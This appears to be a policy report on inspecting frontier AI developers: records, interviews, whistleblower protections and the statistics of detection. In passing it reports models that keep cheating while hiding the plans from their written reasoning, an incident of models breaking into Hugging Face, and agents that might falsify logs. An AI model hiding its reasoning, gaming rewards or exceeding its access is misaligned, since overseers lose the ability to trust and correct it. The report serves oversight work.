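| Automated review of training code | Similar tools check code for bugs | Inspectors need the code that actually ran |
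| Re-running parts of a run | Tested on small models | Needs trusted machines; repeats may not match |
| Electricity sensors | Tested on single chips and in simulations | Small runs on large clusters |
| Devices that read data between chips | Need design and testing | Could be used for spying or sabotage |
| Secure operation counters in chips | Need years of development | Existing counters are for debugging and easy to tamper with |

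### Whole-lab inspections

Scher and Thiergart argue that broader access can often replace missing technology. AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) takes this idea furthest by proposing "whole-lab inspection", in which American and Chinese inspectors would work inside the other country's frontier developers. They could read internal messages, work logs, code and computing records, question staff, and enter data centres. AI agents would help them search the records.

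Inspections could expose trade secrets, since an inspector with a login could simply read them. AI Frontiers argues that this would change little because the two governments can already steal secrets by bribing staff or hacking. But theft takes effort and may fail. The argument also doesn't address a company's fear that its secrets will reach a commercial rival rather than a foreign government.

A country could also do the forbidden work at an undeclared site. The proposal would compare chip makers' production and sales records with the chips at declared sites, then use satellite images and electricity data to look for undeclared chips. These checks could reveal a missing shipment of 50,000 chips, but probably not a few hundred. National security agencies would also be reluctant to let foreign inspectors into a classified data centre. Supporters could treat a refusal as grounds for sanctions,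 but they still wouldn't know what was happening inside.

Whole-lab inspection would still give inspectors a much better chance of noticing an unapproved run at a known company. They would see engineers discussing it, managers allocating chips to it and accountants paying for it. Hiding all this every day is much harder than relabelling a job. The proposal needs no new invention, but inspectors would depend on logs that a company, or its agents, might falsify.

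### How nuclear inspectors combine their methods

Nuclear inspectors don't expect a surprise visit to do all the work. Countries declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), and plant operators keep accounts of it. Inspectors compare what a plant should have with what they measure:

missing material = opening stock + arrivals − departures − closing stock

Between visits, cameras and seals show whether anyone has moved the material. Short-notice visits can catch what the accounts and cameras might miss. At uranium enrichment plants, for example, inspectors can ask to enter the centrifuge halls at times the operator cannot predict. Otherwise, an operator might rearrange the pipes to make weapons-grade uranium and change them back before a scheduled visit.

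At a large plant, accounts alone are not precise enough to show whether a bomb's worth of plutonium is missing. The IAEA treats 8 kilograms as roughly enough for a bomb. If a plant processes 8,000 kilograms a year and its measurements are off by 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs. Errors in measuring computing power could hide a training run in the same way, so inspectors also need the other methods.

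*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposes a similar combination for computing power. Data centres would submit regular usage reports, and inspectors would later check that the chips matched the reports and had not been tampered with. On a surprise visit, inspectors would be checking existing records instead of trying to reconstruct months of work in a day.

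The nuclear system also shows the danger of inspecting only what a country declares. Before the 1991 Gulf War, the IAEA regularly checked Iraq's declared material at the Tuwaitha research centre while Iraq ran a secret weapons programme, partly in other buildings on the same site. The agency later gained wider access under the Additional Protocol. The Chemical Weapons Convention goes further by letting a member country request a short-notice inspection of any site in another member country, which cannot refuse. No country has ever used this power, according to Scher. Inspectors of AI developers might likewise have a right that is too politically risky to use.

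Nuclear material can leave traces that inspectors find months later. In 2003 Iran kept the IAEA from taking samples at the Kalaye Electric Company workshop for months and renovated the building in the meantime, but the samples still contained particles of enriched uranium. Inspectors have no comparable physical test to show what a chip computed months earlier. If nobody kept a reliable record at the time, the evidence may be gone, so continuous records matter even more at an AI developer than at a nuclear plant.

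### Looking from outside the fence

Outsiders can sometimes discover undeclared activity without entering a site. In 2024 xAI opened a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, and began installing gas turbines to power it. Aerial images from March 2025 showed 35 turbines, according to the NAACP, a civil rights organisation. According to HackSignal's *Environmental Group Exposes xAI's Hidden Pollution*, the city's mayor said xAI claimed to be running only 15. In April the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, released thermal images in which 33 turbines were hot, which suggests they were running.

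xAI said that its temporary generators complied with all applicable laws. Floodlight's *'A different set of rules'* reports that county officials also maintained that the turbines needed no permit, although longstanding federal policy said otherwise. In July the county issued a permit for 15. The dispute was therefore about pollution rules, but the images had settled how many turbines were running.

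A similar dispute followed across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI is running 59 unpermitted gas turbines, twice what it has admitted*, reports that regulators' emails showed xAI had installed 59 turbines without permits for its second large data centre, about twice as many as it had admitted. Stan (2026), in *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines*, reports that a judge has since refused to dismiss an NAACP lawsuit over the turbines. The case has not yet established that the company broke the law.

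The flight over Memphis worked like an unannounced inspection, because the company had no notice and could not hide the heat. It also suggests roughly how much computing an outsider might uncover. The 18 turbines beyond the claimed 15 could power about 150,000 chips if each turbine supplied 12 megawatts and each chip used 1.4 kilowatts including cooling.

A thermal image can't show whether chips are training a model, answering customers' questions or waiting for work. It would also reveal little about a developer that takes its power from the grid or rents part of a shared data centre. Outside observation is most useful for finding sites and capacity that should be on a developer's list. Inspectors can then visit those sites and ask what the machines are doing.

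### What inspectors could detect

Inspectors would probably detect an undeclared large training run on machines they know about. A run of 10²⁶ operations needs either most of the cluster for a month or a smaller part of it for much longer, and either would leave a large amount of computing time unaccounted for. An unannounced visit helps inspectors catch the run in progress, but it is not essential if a cloud provider or utility has reliable usage figures. Inspectors would be much less likely to detect a run at a data centre they do not know about, unless payments or a missing shipment of chips led them to it. Even on known machines, a run of 10²⁴ operations could go unnoticed among ordinary experiments.

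**A skipped safety test** should be easy to detect if the rules say which tests the developer must complete and by when. Running a test uses chips and produces answers, so inspectors can ask for the scheduler entry and the model's raw output, not just a summary of the score. To catch fabricated answers, they can repeat some of the questions on the checkpoint the developer claims to have tested. Many tests take only hours or days, so a developer given advance notice could run the missing ones before inspectors arrived. If the rules only require "appropriate testing", inspectors may find that a test is missing but be unable to call it a violation.

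Anyone can change the date on a file in seconds, so **a backdated test result** may look genuine on its own. Inspectors should compare it with other events. If a manager approved a model on 3 June and the result is dated 1 June, but the scheduler log shows that nobody tested the model until 9 June, that date is false. A careful forger would change the log too. To expose such changes, the developer could send an outside body a hash of each day's records. *SciCheck* uses a version of this, with a single hash covering all the checkpoints from one stage of training. *AIBoMGen* (2026) creates a signed record of a whole training job, though so far only for simple models that sort or predict data. Daily hashes would let inspectors detect almost any later change to the files, even on an announced visit. If there are no hashes, the inspectors' best chance may be to arrive while someone is still altering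 the records.

A risky training method would be the hardest to detect. In March 2025 OpenAI researchers reported that penalising a model for writing down its plans to cheat could lead it to keep cheating without writing them down. A developer could add such a penalty with a few lines of code, or with one sentence in the instructions to the AI that scores the model's answers. The penalty would barely affect chip-hours or the electricity bill.

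Inspectors who know about the run and know what to look for could find the penalty by reading the code and the scoring instructions. Scher suggests that AI could review all of a developer's training code and report only possible violations, which would protect trade secrets. Inspectors would then need to confirm that they had received the code that actually ran, perhaps by re-running part of the training. But if the developer used the method in a short, undeclared run, or if nobody yet knows the method is dangerous, inspectors would probably miss it.

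## Interviewing staff

An inspector could study a developer's training code for a week and miss a risky line that the engineer who wrote it could point out in a minute. Staff also know about decisions that leave little trace in the records, such as a manager's refusal to delay a launch. Whether they talk about these things depends on how the inspector runs the interview and what they think could happen to them afterwards.

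### What staff know that the records leave out

Staff can tell inspectors things that a test log doesn't show, for example that a team given four days for a safety test had asked for two weeks. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed the safety testing of GPT-4o into about a week, and had invited staff to a launch party before anyone knew whether the model was safe to release. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners. An inspector with only the results would have seen completed tests and no sign of a dispute.

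Staff can also say who raised a concern and who overruled it. Months before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, two employees emailed top executives to warn about weak security. The executives told them that the tests had to move as fast as possible so the models could come out on time, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security* (2026). A letter by 20 Democratic members of Congress, reported in Constantin's *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'* (2026), says the employees complained specifically that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during testing. The letter adds that OpenAI did not mention these warnings when it answered earlier questions from Congressman Greg Casar in August.

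Either of the two employees could have told an inspector when the warning emails were sent and to whom. An inspector could in principle have found the emails without talking to anyone, but staff at a large company send millions of emails.

Interviews are also the quickest way to learn how far practice has drifted from written procedure. This drift matters because, as Apollo Research argues, the way a company handles a model can often contribute as much to the risk as the model does. A policy may require two people to approve each new permission for an agent, while everyone on the team knows that one of them approves whatever the other sends. In 2024 an expert panel convened by the US Federal Aviation Administration reported on Boeing's safety culture after more than 250 interviews. It found that Boeing's written procedures were complicated and changed so often that they confused staff. Some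 employees also hesitated to report problems, because the managers who judged their performance could end up investigating their reports.

Employees can misremember dates, repeat rumours or hold grudges, and one who calls a test "rushed" may only mean that it took less time than its author wanted. Interviews are therefore most useful for helping inspectors decide which records to check next.

### Lessons from factory interviews

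Workers seem to say more away from the workplace. In Guangdong, employees whom managers had coached for audits spoke openly to two former factory workers outside the gates. But the interviewers were different too, so it isn't clear how much of the candour came from being off site.

If managers choose which staff are interviewed, they can pick loyal ones. The Fair Food Program, which monitors working conditions on tomato farms in Florida and several other American states, avoids this by interviewing at least half the workers on a farm. A grower then has little chance of keeping every unhappy worker away from the auditors, and no worker stands out for having spoken to them.

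Many factory audits rely heavily on group interviews because they save time. SMETA, one of the most widely used audit formats, has had auditors at a factory with 101 to 500 workers interview 26 of them, six alone and 20 in groups of five. Anything a worker says in a group can reach the supervisor the same day. At an AI developer, group interviews would therefore be a poor way to find out who ignored a warning, but they would still be a good way to learn how a system works, since engineers correct each other's mistakes.

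The best experimental evidence concerns deniability. The economist Laura Boudreau and colleagues surveyed more than 2,000 workers at a large Bangladeshi clothing manufacturer by phone about harassment. For some workers, the software recorded a random share of "no" answers as "yes". The workers knew this, and a manager who saw the data could not tell whether a particular worker had really complained. After correcting for the added "yes" answers, the researchers found that workers reported sexual harassment 3.7 times as often as under ordinary questioning, and physical harassment 3.9 times as often. Neither building rapport with the worker first nor leaving out which team the worker belonged to made a significant difference overall.

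Inspectors could use the same method at an AI company. Suppose they ask 100 engineers whether anyone has told them to skip a required test, and the software changes a fifth of the "no" answers to "yes". If *p* is the true share of "yes" answers, the recorded share will be about

*p* + 0.2 × (1 − *p*)

If the software records 28 "yes" answers, *p* is about 0.1, so roughly ten of the 100 engineers really said yes. The random changes create a margin of error of about nine people, which is tolerable for a group of 100 but makes the method useless for a team of eight. The method also gives inspectors only a number, so they would need ordinary interviews to find out which test someone had skipped.

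Complaint lines can pick up problems between visits. The Bangladesh Accord, a binding agreement that clothing brands and trade unions signed after the Rana Plaza collapse, ran one for about 1,600 factories and two million workers. By 2020 workers had filed well over 1,000 complaints, many about matters outside the Accord's safety remit, such as unpaid wages. Workers could keep their names from the factory. The Accord sent its own engineers to check safety complaints, and a factory that retaliated risked losing the business of every brand that had signed.

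Few complaint lines at AI companies have that kind of power behind them. The low number of complaints is also a reason not to rely on a line alone. A thousand complaints from two million workers is one for every 2,000 workers, and at that rate the staff of a 5,000-person developer would make only two or three in six years.

### How AI company staff differ

Fear probably won't keep everyone at a frontier developer from talking. An AI researcher who loses a job can usually find another well-paid one, which a garment worker in Myanmar cannot count on. Many researchers also speak up when they can do so together. *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, a letter by three dismissed OpenAI researchers (Korbak, Wang and Balesni), reports that 394 of the company's employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier.

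Many employees have a lot of money tied up in their employer. In May 2024 the press revealed that OpenAI had been asking departing staff to promise never to criticise the company, and threatening to cancel their vested equity if they refused. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said his equity was about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI then dropped the threat and released former staff from the promise. Even without such a threat, an employee with shares could lose money if an inspector's finding delays a launch.

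Some staff also have less freedom to change jobs than their salaries suggest. A foreign researcher on an H-1B visa generally has 60 days after losing a job to find a new sponsor, change status or leave the United States.

Nearly all staff have signed confidentiality terms, and an engineer may not know whether those terms allow them to answer an inspector's question. An answer can also reveal who gave it. If five people run the biosecurity tests and the report says that "a member of staff" saw a test stop early, the team's manager has only five people to suspect and a record of who was in the building that day.

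### The dismissals at OpenAI

On 1 October 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. OpenAI said they had mishandled sensitive information outside its established procedures. Korbak had been METR's technical contact during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on it.

Korbak, Balesni and Wang each describe a different reason for being fired. Korbak says that OpenAI gave the reason verbally, not in writing, and that it was how Korbak had communicated with METR (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). "Talking to METR was my job," Korbak wrote. Balesni reports hearing that the company had lost trust because Balesni was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations". The quotation comes from *The White House wants AI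 companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026), a commentary by people who help AI whistleblowers and so have a side in the dispute. Wang's case involved an executive's email account, which Wang had permission to use for recruiting. Wang says that IT staff failed to remove the access when asked, and that Wang opened a sensitive message by accident and told the executive within minutes.

In a letter published on 8 October, the three deny that their dealings with outsiders went beyond their jobs. They write that OpenAI was still developing its policies for the Hugging Face investigation during the work, and that Korbak tried to follow them as they stood at the time. Balesni, who was working on an agreement between companies to keep AI reasoning readable, says that board members and senior executives knew about these contacts. The three also deny leaking to the press, and warn that the abrupt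 dismissals have left former colleagues afraid to raise concerns and unsure what is allowed.

OpenAI rejected this account the next day. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) quotes the company's statement that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". According to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI researchers say they were fired over safety warnings* (2026), the company said its investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond what the three had disclosed, and that it never dismisses anyone for raising concerns. OpenAI told Forlini it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no details and did not connect the dismissals with METR.

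More details came out later in October. According to the congressional letter, as Constantin relays it, OpenAI reportedly dismissed the researchers after checking their personal phones and finding disappearing messages switched on in their Signal chats with Ryan Greenblatt. Greenblatt was then at Redwood Research and one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face incident. The three say they never shared OpenAI's confidential information outside the company. The disappearing messages don't show whether they did, because people use that setting for ordinary privacy as well as to hide leaks. The members of Congress asked OpenAI to explain by 13 November what the researchers had shared and why it justified dismissal.

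Outsiders can't tell from this who is right. If the researchers broke rules that everyone understood, colleagues who follow the rules have less to fear. But the uncertainty is a problem for an inspector, because an employee who has seen METR's own contact lose a job, and has heard two incompatible explanations, may decide it is safest to give any outsider short answers. Nobody has measured how common that reaction is at OpenAI. The evidence for it comes mainly from the three people dismissed, and a survey with randomly altered answers would be one way to check.

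### What Apollo may publish from interviews

Apollo Research's agreement with OpenAI bars Apollo from publishing information from discussions with employees unless OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms that Mowshowitz quotes. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. Apollo calls the right to describe such conditions "meta-transparency" and regards it as essential to the pilot.

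The term has a reasonable purpose, because without it one engineer's mistake about how a monitor works could become a published finding about the company. It also gives evaluators a reason to look for documents, which they should do anyway.

However, it gives OpenAI control over what only staff can describe. If an executive overruled a concern in a meeting without notes, Apollo's only evidence may be three consistent accounts, and OpenAI would decide whether the public hears about them. Readers of a statement that OpenAI "declined to attest to one finding about the approval process" would learn that Apollo had found something, but little about how serious it was.

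Asking the company to attest to a claim from an interview can also expose the source. If the claim concerns a meeting that only four people attended, the company can infer that one of them talked. Evaluators could reduce this risk by submitting many claims at once, including routine ones, and by interviewing everyone who attended.

How much any of this matters will depend on whom Apollo can interview. According to Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, has complained that OpenAI now interprets the whole assessment as covering one part of one model's training. OpenAI says this mischaracterises the initial access.

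### Whether whistleblower laws cover the answers

California's SB 53 forbids frontier developers from punishing employees for reporting dangers, or using contracts to stop them from reporting, but it protects only employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. To be protected, they must reasonably believe that the developer has broken the law or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as a risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

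The protection also depends on who receives the report. SB 53 covers reports to the state's attorney general, federal authorities, the employee's superiors, and colleagues with the authority to investigate or correct the problem. METR and Apollo are not on that list, so an engineer who told them about a shortened test would probably have no protection under SB 53. California's general whistleblower law covers more kinds of employee and also protects what they tell a public body holding an inquiry. It would therefore protect an employee who answered a state inspector's questions about suspected violations, but not one who answered the same questions from a private evaluator.

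In the European Union, the whistleblower directive has applied to breaches of the AI Act since 2 August 2026. It covers employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff, and they cannot sign these rights away, though an engineer in San Francisco would probably struggle to use it. An employer that dismisses someone who made a protected report has to prove that the report was not the reason. The directive protects reports to the company's own channel or to a designated authority. It protects statements to the public only in a few circumstances, such as when there is an imminent danger or an authority has failed to act in time.

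A private evaluator is not a designated authority either. But the directive lets a company appoint an outsider to run its internal reporting channel, so a developer could appoint the evaluator. Staff in Dublin or Paris who reported a breach to the evaluator through this channel would then have legal protection.

| Who hears about the problem | California SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive |
|---|---|---|
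| A superior or the company's reporting channel | Protected | Protected |
| A government inspector | Protected if from the attorney general's office or a federal authority | Protected if from a designated authority |
| A private evaluator | Not protected | Protected only if the evaluator runs a reporting channel |
| A journalist | Not protected | Protected in a few circumstances |

Legal protection covers only answers about a breach of the law or, in California, a catastrophic danger. In June 2024, current and former staff of OpenAI and Google DeepMind objected in an open letter that ordinary whistleblower protections focus on illegal activity, while many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. There are more rules now, but an executive who rushes a test may still not be breaking any of them.

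The simplest remedy is a contract, signed before any visit, in which the developer promises that answering an accredited inspector does not breach confidentiality and that it will not try to find out who said what. The contract can list exceptions, such as customer data. An official from the attorney general's office could also take part in the interviews, so that the law would cover more of the answers.

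### A workable procedure

On the day of the visit, the inspectors draw names from the full staff list they took from the login system. A random draw from the whole list can easily miss the few people who know about a problem. If 20 of 1,000 staff know that someone cut a test short, 30 random interviews have only about a 45% chance of including one of them. If all 20 work in a department of 100 that tests and releases models, 15 random interviews there raise the chance to about 97%.

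Those people still have to be willing to talk. If each of the 20 has a one in four chance of mentioning the problem, the chance that the inspectors hear about it from the 15 interviews falls to a little over half. Making people more willing to talk can therefore matter more than adding interviews. The other 15 interviews should go to people elsewhere in the company, both because the inspectors may be wrong about where the problem is and to make it harder to guess who spoke up.

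Inspectors interview each employee without a manager or company lawyer in the room, although the employee can bring a personal lawyer. Two pairs of inspectors working in parallel can hold 30 half-hour interviews in about seven and a half hours. Teammates should have their interviews at the same time or back to back, before they can compare notes.

Everyone in similar work gets the same factual questions, ideally about the last time something happened. "Do you review serious alarms?" invites the answer in the policy. These questions are harder to answer from a policy:

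| What the policy says | What to ask | What to check afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Tests finish before approval | When did the last test finish, and when did you hear about the approval? | Scheduler log and approval date |
| Staff read every serious alarm | What was the last alarm you closed, and what did you do about it? | The alarm's history |
| Agents get only the access they need | What happens if an agent lacks a permission late at night? | History of permission changes |
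| Anyone can ask for a delay | Who last asked for one, and what was the reply? | Emails and meeting notes from that week |

If two engineers say that a test finished on Thursday and a third remembers it still running on Monday, the inspectors check the scheduler log. If it shows the test running until Monday evening and the approval dated Friday, their finding no longer depends on the third engineer's memory, and they can report it without mentioning the interview.

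Inspectors should also let staff talk later, away from the office. They can give every employee, not just the 30, contact details for someone outside the company who will stay available for several months. Staff should not use company devices to make contact. Given the reports about phone checks at OpenAI, meeting in person may be safer than sending any message. People who left in the past year are also worth calling because they no longer have a job to lose, though many still have shares.

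A few months later, the inspectors should ask interviewees whether anyone has questioned them about what they said, as managers did at V.K. Garment. They should also check which interviewees have left or lost access to systems. If about 10% of staff normally leave each year, around three of the 30 interviewees would be gone after a year. Eight or more would leave by chance less than 1% of the time, so the developer should have to explain that many departures.

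### Coaching and standing fear

Coached employees tend to describe the policy better than they describe their own daily work. They use the same phrases as their colleagues, often a lawyer's phrases, and become vague when the inspector asks what happened last Tuesday. They also report no exceptions to the policy. Somebody in any busy engineering team has skipped a step, so a group of employees is more believable if they remember different exceptions than if none of them can remember any.

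Staff may innocently give matching answers because they took the same training course, and company lawyers normally advise them to stick to what they know. So inspectors should follow up by asking about a detail nobody would think to rehearse, such as who was on call on a particular night, and compare the answers with the rota.

Surprise makes last-minute coaching difficult. With a week's notice, a company can rehearse interviews and arrange for an employee who might give damaging answers to be away. With an hour's notice, it can do little more than send a message warning everyone to be careful, and inspectors can ask to see that message. But a company can also train its staff every year in how to answer inspectors, just as the underage worker in India had to memorise a false date of birth long before any audit.

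Fear of dismissal or of losing equity is also present every day, so hiding the date of the visit does nothing to reduce it. Surprise may even make it worse. An engineer who has never thought about what the confidentiality agreement allows, and has two minutes to decide, will probably say as little as possible. Korbak and colleagues asked OpenAI to set out clearly how employees may work with outside safety organisations. If staff have had such a rule for months before an inspection, inspectors can spend the interview on their questions instead of on whether the engineer is allowed to answer them.

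## What a clean inspection proves and how often to inspect

When inspectors find no violation, the developer may have none, or the inspectors may have missed one. The chance that a violation exists despite the clean result depends on the detection rate and on how likely a violation seemed before the visit. Nobody has measured either figure for an AI developer, so the percentages in the worked examples below are illustrative.

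### Updating on a clean visit

Suppose 20 of 100 developers have a serious violation. Inspectors visit all 100 without warning, find 40% of the violations, and never raise a false alarm. They catch 8 violators and miss 12. The other 80 developers also get a clean result, so 12 of the 92 clean results are wrong. A clean surprise visit therefore lowers the chance of a violation from 20% to about 13%.

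If the inspectors instead give notice and find only 10% of violations, they miss 18 of the 20, so 18 of the 98 clean results are wrong. The chance of a violation after a clean result is still about 18%, compared with 20% before the visit.

Bayes' rule gives the same answers for any starting chance *p* and detection rate *d*:

chance after a clean visit = *p* × (1 − *d*) ÷ (1 − *p* × *d*)

If the visits were independent, so that a violation missed once is no harder to find the next time, a violation would have a 0.6⁴, or 13%, chance of escaping four surprise visits. Four clean visits would then lower the chance of a violation to about 3%.

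It is easier to estimate a detection rate by breaking detection into steps and multiplying the chances that each one succeeds. *Sub-national modelling of surveillance sensitivity to inform declaration of disease elimination* (Nightingale, Pham-Minh and colleagues, 2026) did this for polio in Nigeria, using the chances that an infected child becomes paralysed (about 1 in 200), that a clinic reports the case, that staff collect a usable sample, and that the laboratory finds the virus. At an AI developer, there might be an 80% chance that the logs still hold a trace of the violation, a 90% chance that inspectors get into the right system, a 70% chance that they pick the right sessions, and an 80% chance that they recognise what they see. Multiplying these gives a detection rate of about 40%, and the rate would be zero if any one of them were zero.

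A developer could also let a trusted security officer plant 20 harmless gaps in its monitoring before a visit. If the inspectors found 8, their estimated detection rate would be 40%, but with so few gaps the true rate could plausibly be from 19% to 64%. One clean visit would then leave the chance of a violation between 8% and 17%. Real violations are probably harder to find than planted ones, because someone may be trying to hide them.

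### What repeated visits miss

The fall to 3% depends on the visits being independent, and they often won't be. Suppose each visit has an 80% chance of detecting half of all possible violations and no chance of detecting the other half. The average detection rate is still 40%, and one clean visit still leaves a 13% chance of a violation. But four clean visits leave about 11%, and a hundred would leave about the same, because nearly all the remaining risk comes from violations the method cannot detect.

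For example, inspectors who check the monitoring records of a company's main coding platform will never see agents on computers it rents elsewhere. Each clean visit makes a gap on the main platform less likely but gives no evidence about the rented machines. A single clean visit using a different method, one that would catch 40% of the violations the first method misses, would lower the chance of a violation from 11% to about 7%.

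| Chance of a violation beforehand | One clean announced visit | One clean surprise visit | Four clean surprise visits, independent | Four clean surprise visits, half of violations invisible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.5% | 3% | 0.7% | 2.6% |
| 20% | 18% | 13% | 3% | 11% |
| 50% | 47% | 38% | 11% | 33% |

Inspectors who always check the same places can miss faults elsewhere. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the example of an auditor who checks 8 of a company's 20 controls each year and notices 80% of the faults in them. The chance of finding a particular fault is 32% in one audit and 69% over three, if the auditor makes a new selection of controls each year. An auditor who checked the same eight every time would have only about a 40% chance after three years, and further audits would hardly raise it.

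A long run of clean results can mislead, as it did in Nigeria. Polio surveillance there found no wild virus for 23 months from July 2014, and Nightingale and colleagues calculate that this made it 85% likely that the country was free of the virus. In July 2016 the virus turned up in four patients and four healthy contacts, all in Borno, a state where the Boko Haram insurgency had kept health workers out of many communities. The discovery doesn't refute the calculation, which left about a one-in-seven chance that the virus was still present. An earlier study had predicted with more than 99% probability that if the virus was still there, someone would detect a case by the end of 2015.

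### How quickly a clean result goes out of date

A clean result also becomes less informative over time because new violations can start after the inspectors leave. Watkins, Martin and colleagues (2009) allowed for a similar risk in *An evaluation of the sensitivity of acute flaccid paralysis surveillance* when they estimated how likely Australia was to be free of polio. They discounted each month's negative findings because a traveller could have brought the virus in since, as one did in 2007.

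AI developers change much faster. Brundage and colleagues warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading in some respects within days or weeks. Suppose a developer without a violation has a 5% chance of starting one between quarterly visits, and violations last until somebody finds them. Four clean surprise visits would then leave a 9% chance of a violation instead of 3%. However many more clean visits followed, the chance just before each one would settle at

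chance of a new violation ÷ detection rate = 0.05 ÷ 0.4 = 12.5%

and the chance just after it at about 8%.

Visiting twice as often would lower the chance after a clean visit to about 4%, while doubling the detection rate to 80% would lower it to about 1%. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* likewise concludes that the detection rate in each audit matters more than how often audits happen. A regulator that can afford either more visits or better-prepared inspectors should usually choose the inspectors, although raising a detection rate from 40% to 80% could be very difficult.

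### Visit frequency and record retention

Some violations end before anyone visits. A developer might switch off a slow monitor for the last 10 days before a launch and then switch it back on. If inspectors made four one-day visits on random dates during the year, the chance that at least one fell within those 10 days would be about 10%. With twelve visits it would be about 28%.

Logs make a much bigger difference. If traces of the practice stay in the logs for another 90 days, inspectors could discover it on any of 100 days instead of 10. Four visits would then have about a 72% chance of finding the practice or its traces. Without the logs, inspectors would need about 46 visits for the same chance. These figures assume that inspectors recognise the traces. If they had an even chance of doing so on each visit, the 72% would fall to about 45%.

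Developers should therefore keep logs for longer than the longest likely gap between visits. If inspectors draw one random date in each quarter, a visit at the start of January and another at the end of June could be almost six months apart, so 90 days of logs would not be enough. A company visited in early January would also know that it would not be visited again until April. Inspectors can avoid this by holding a draw every week with a 1 in 13 chance of a visit, which still averages four visits a year. The gaps would be less regular, with about a 12% chance of no visit in a given six months and less than 2% in a given year, so a year would be a sensible minimum for keeping logs.

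Storage is cheap by comparison. At $20 per terabyte per month, keeping 50 terabytes of transcripts for a year costs $12,000. A stronger objection is that old transcripts can contain personal data and trade secrets, which a thief could steal. A developer could reduce that risk by deleting customers' conversations sooner than its own agents' transcripts and by encrypting both. It also has to keep the monitoring settings, permission changes and records of deletions, because a transcript alone may not show whether a monitor was running. These records are useful only if staff can't delete or alter them.

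### Deterrence

A developer that expects inspectors to catch a violation may decide not to commit it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* expresses this as a simple condition. A company that cares only about money will comply if

cost of complying < chance of detection × (fine + other losses)

Suppose monitoring a group of agents costs $2 million a year and inspectors have a 40% chance of noticing if the developer leaves them unmonitored. California's SB 53 caps the fine at $1 million per violation, so the expected fine for one violation is at most $400,000. The developer saves money by breaking the rule unless it expects that getting caught would also cost it at least $4 million in other ways, such as cancelled contracts.

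In a voluntary scheme with no penalty, like the White House Accord, those other losses have to provide all the deterrence, so in this example they would need to exceed $5 million. They depend on customers, investors or politicians hearing about the violation, so a developer that can keep the finding out of the published report has little to fear. Inspections under such a scheme can still help a company that wants to know its own faults.

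Larger fines don't always reduce cheating, because inspectors may respond by inspecting less. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* treats the inspection rate as fixed, but *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026) discusses this effect, which economists call the paradox of penalties. If breaking a rule saves $2 million and the penalty is $10 million, a 20% chance of detection makes cheating unprofitable. If the penalty rises to $20 million, 10% is enough. An agency that wants to save money may then inspect half as often, and companies will cheat as much as before. In laboratory experiments, higher penalties did lead to fewer inspections, though offenders responded to the penalties more than the theory predicts. A regulator can avoid the problem by fixing the number of visits in advance.

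### Evidence that inspections change behaviour

The best evidence comes from workplace safety in California, where inspectors chose some workplaces in dangerous industries at random. *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss* (Levine, Toffel and Johnson, 2012) compared 409 of these workplaces with 409 similar ones that were eligible but not chosen. Levine (2012) told Congress, in testimony with the same title, that the inspected firms went on to have 9.4% fewer injuries and 26% lower injury costs. The decline seemed to last at least five years, the longest period the researchers studied. They found no sign that inspected firms lost sales or cut jobs.

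The researchers counted injuries from insurance claims because inspectors often make firms keep fuller injury logs, which can make a workplace look more dangerous after a visit. Reported injury rates at very large American factories more than doubled in the late 1980s, after the federal safety agency, OSHA, fined a few of them millions of dollars for poor record-keeping. An AI developer's incident log might also grow after a successful inspection, and that alone would not mean its safety is getting worse.

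A later study of a federal programme found a similar effect. *Improving Regulatory Effectiveness through Better Targeting* (Johnson, Levine and Toffel, 2023) estimated that each randomly assigned inspection prevented 2.4 serious injuries over five years, a 9% reduction. The study covered tens of thousands of workplaces in 28 states, according to the same researchers' article in The Regulatory Review, *Making Workplaces Safer Through Machine Learning* (2024).

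These studies compare inspected workplaces with uninspected ones, so they can't show whether surprise contributed to the improvement. Levine also told Congress that the California study did not measure how the threat of an inspection affects other firms, so it is evidence only that a visit makes the visited firm safer. Safety inspectors can also fine a firm and order repairs, which private evaluators at an AI developer cannot do.

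More frequent inspections improved compliance only slightly in Gujarat, where the experiment on auditors' pay also took place. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) describes a separate experiment in which the state's regulator doubled its rate of inspection at some plants and chose the extra visits at random. Plants just over the legal limit cut their pollution to just below it, but the worst polluters barely changed. The regulator punished only extreme violations, and it was already visiting many of the plants that committed them. According to Microeconomic Insights' *More Precise Regulation can Lower Pollution in India*, an average plant would have escaped a penalty even if inspectors had come every day. The researchers suggest milder but more certain penalties.

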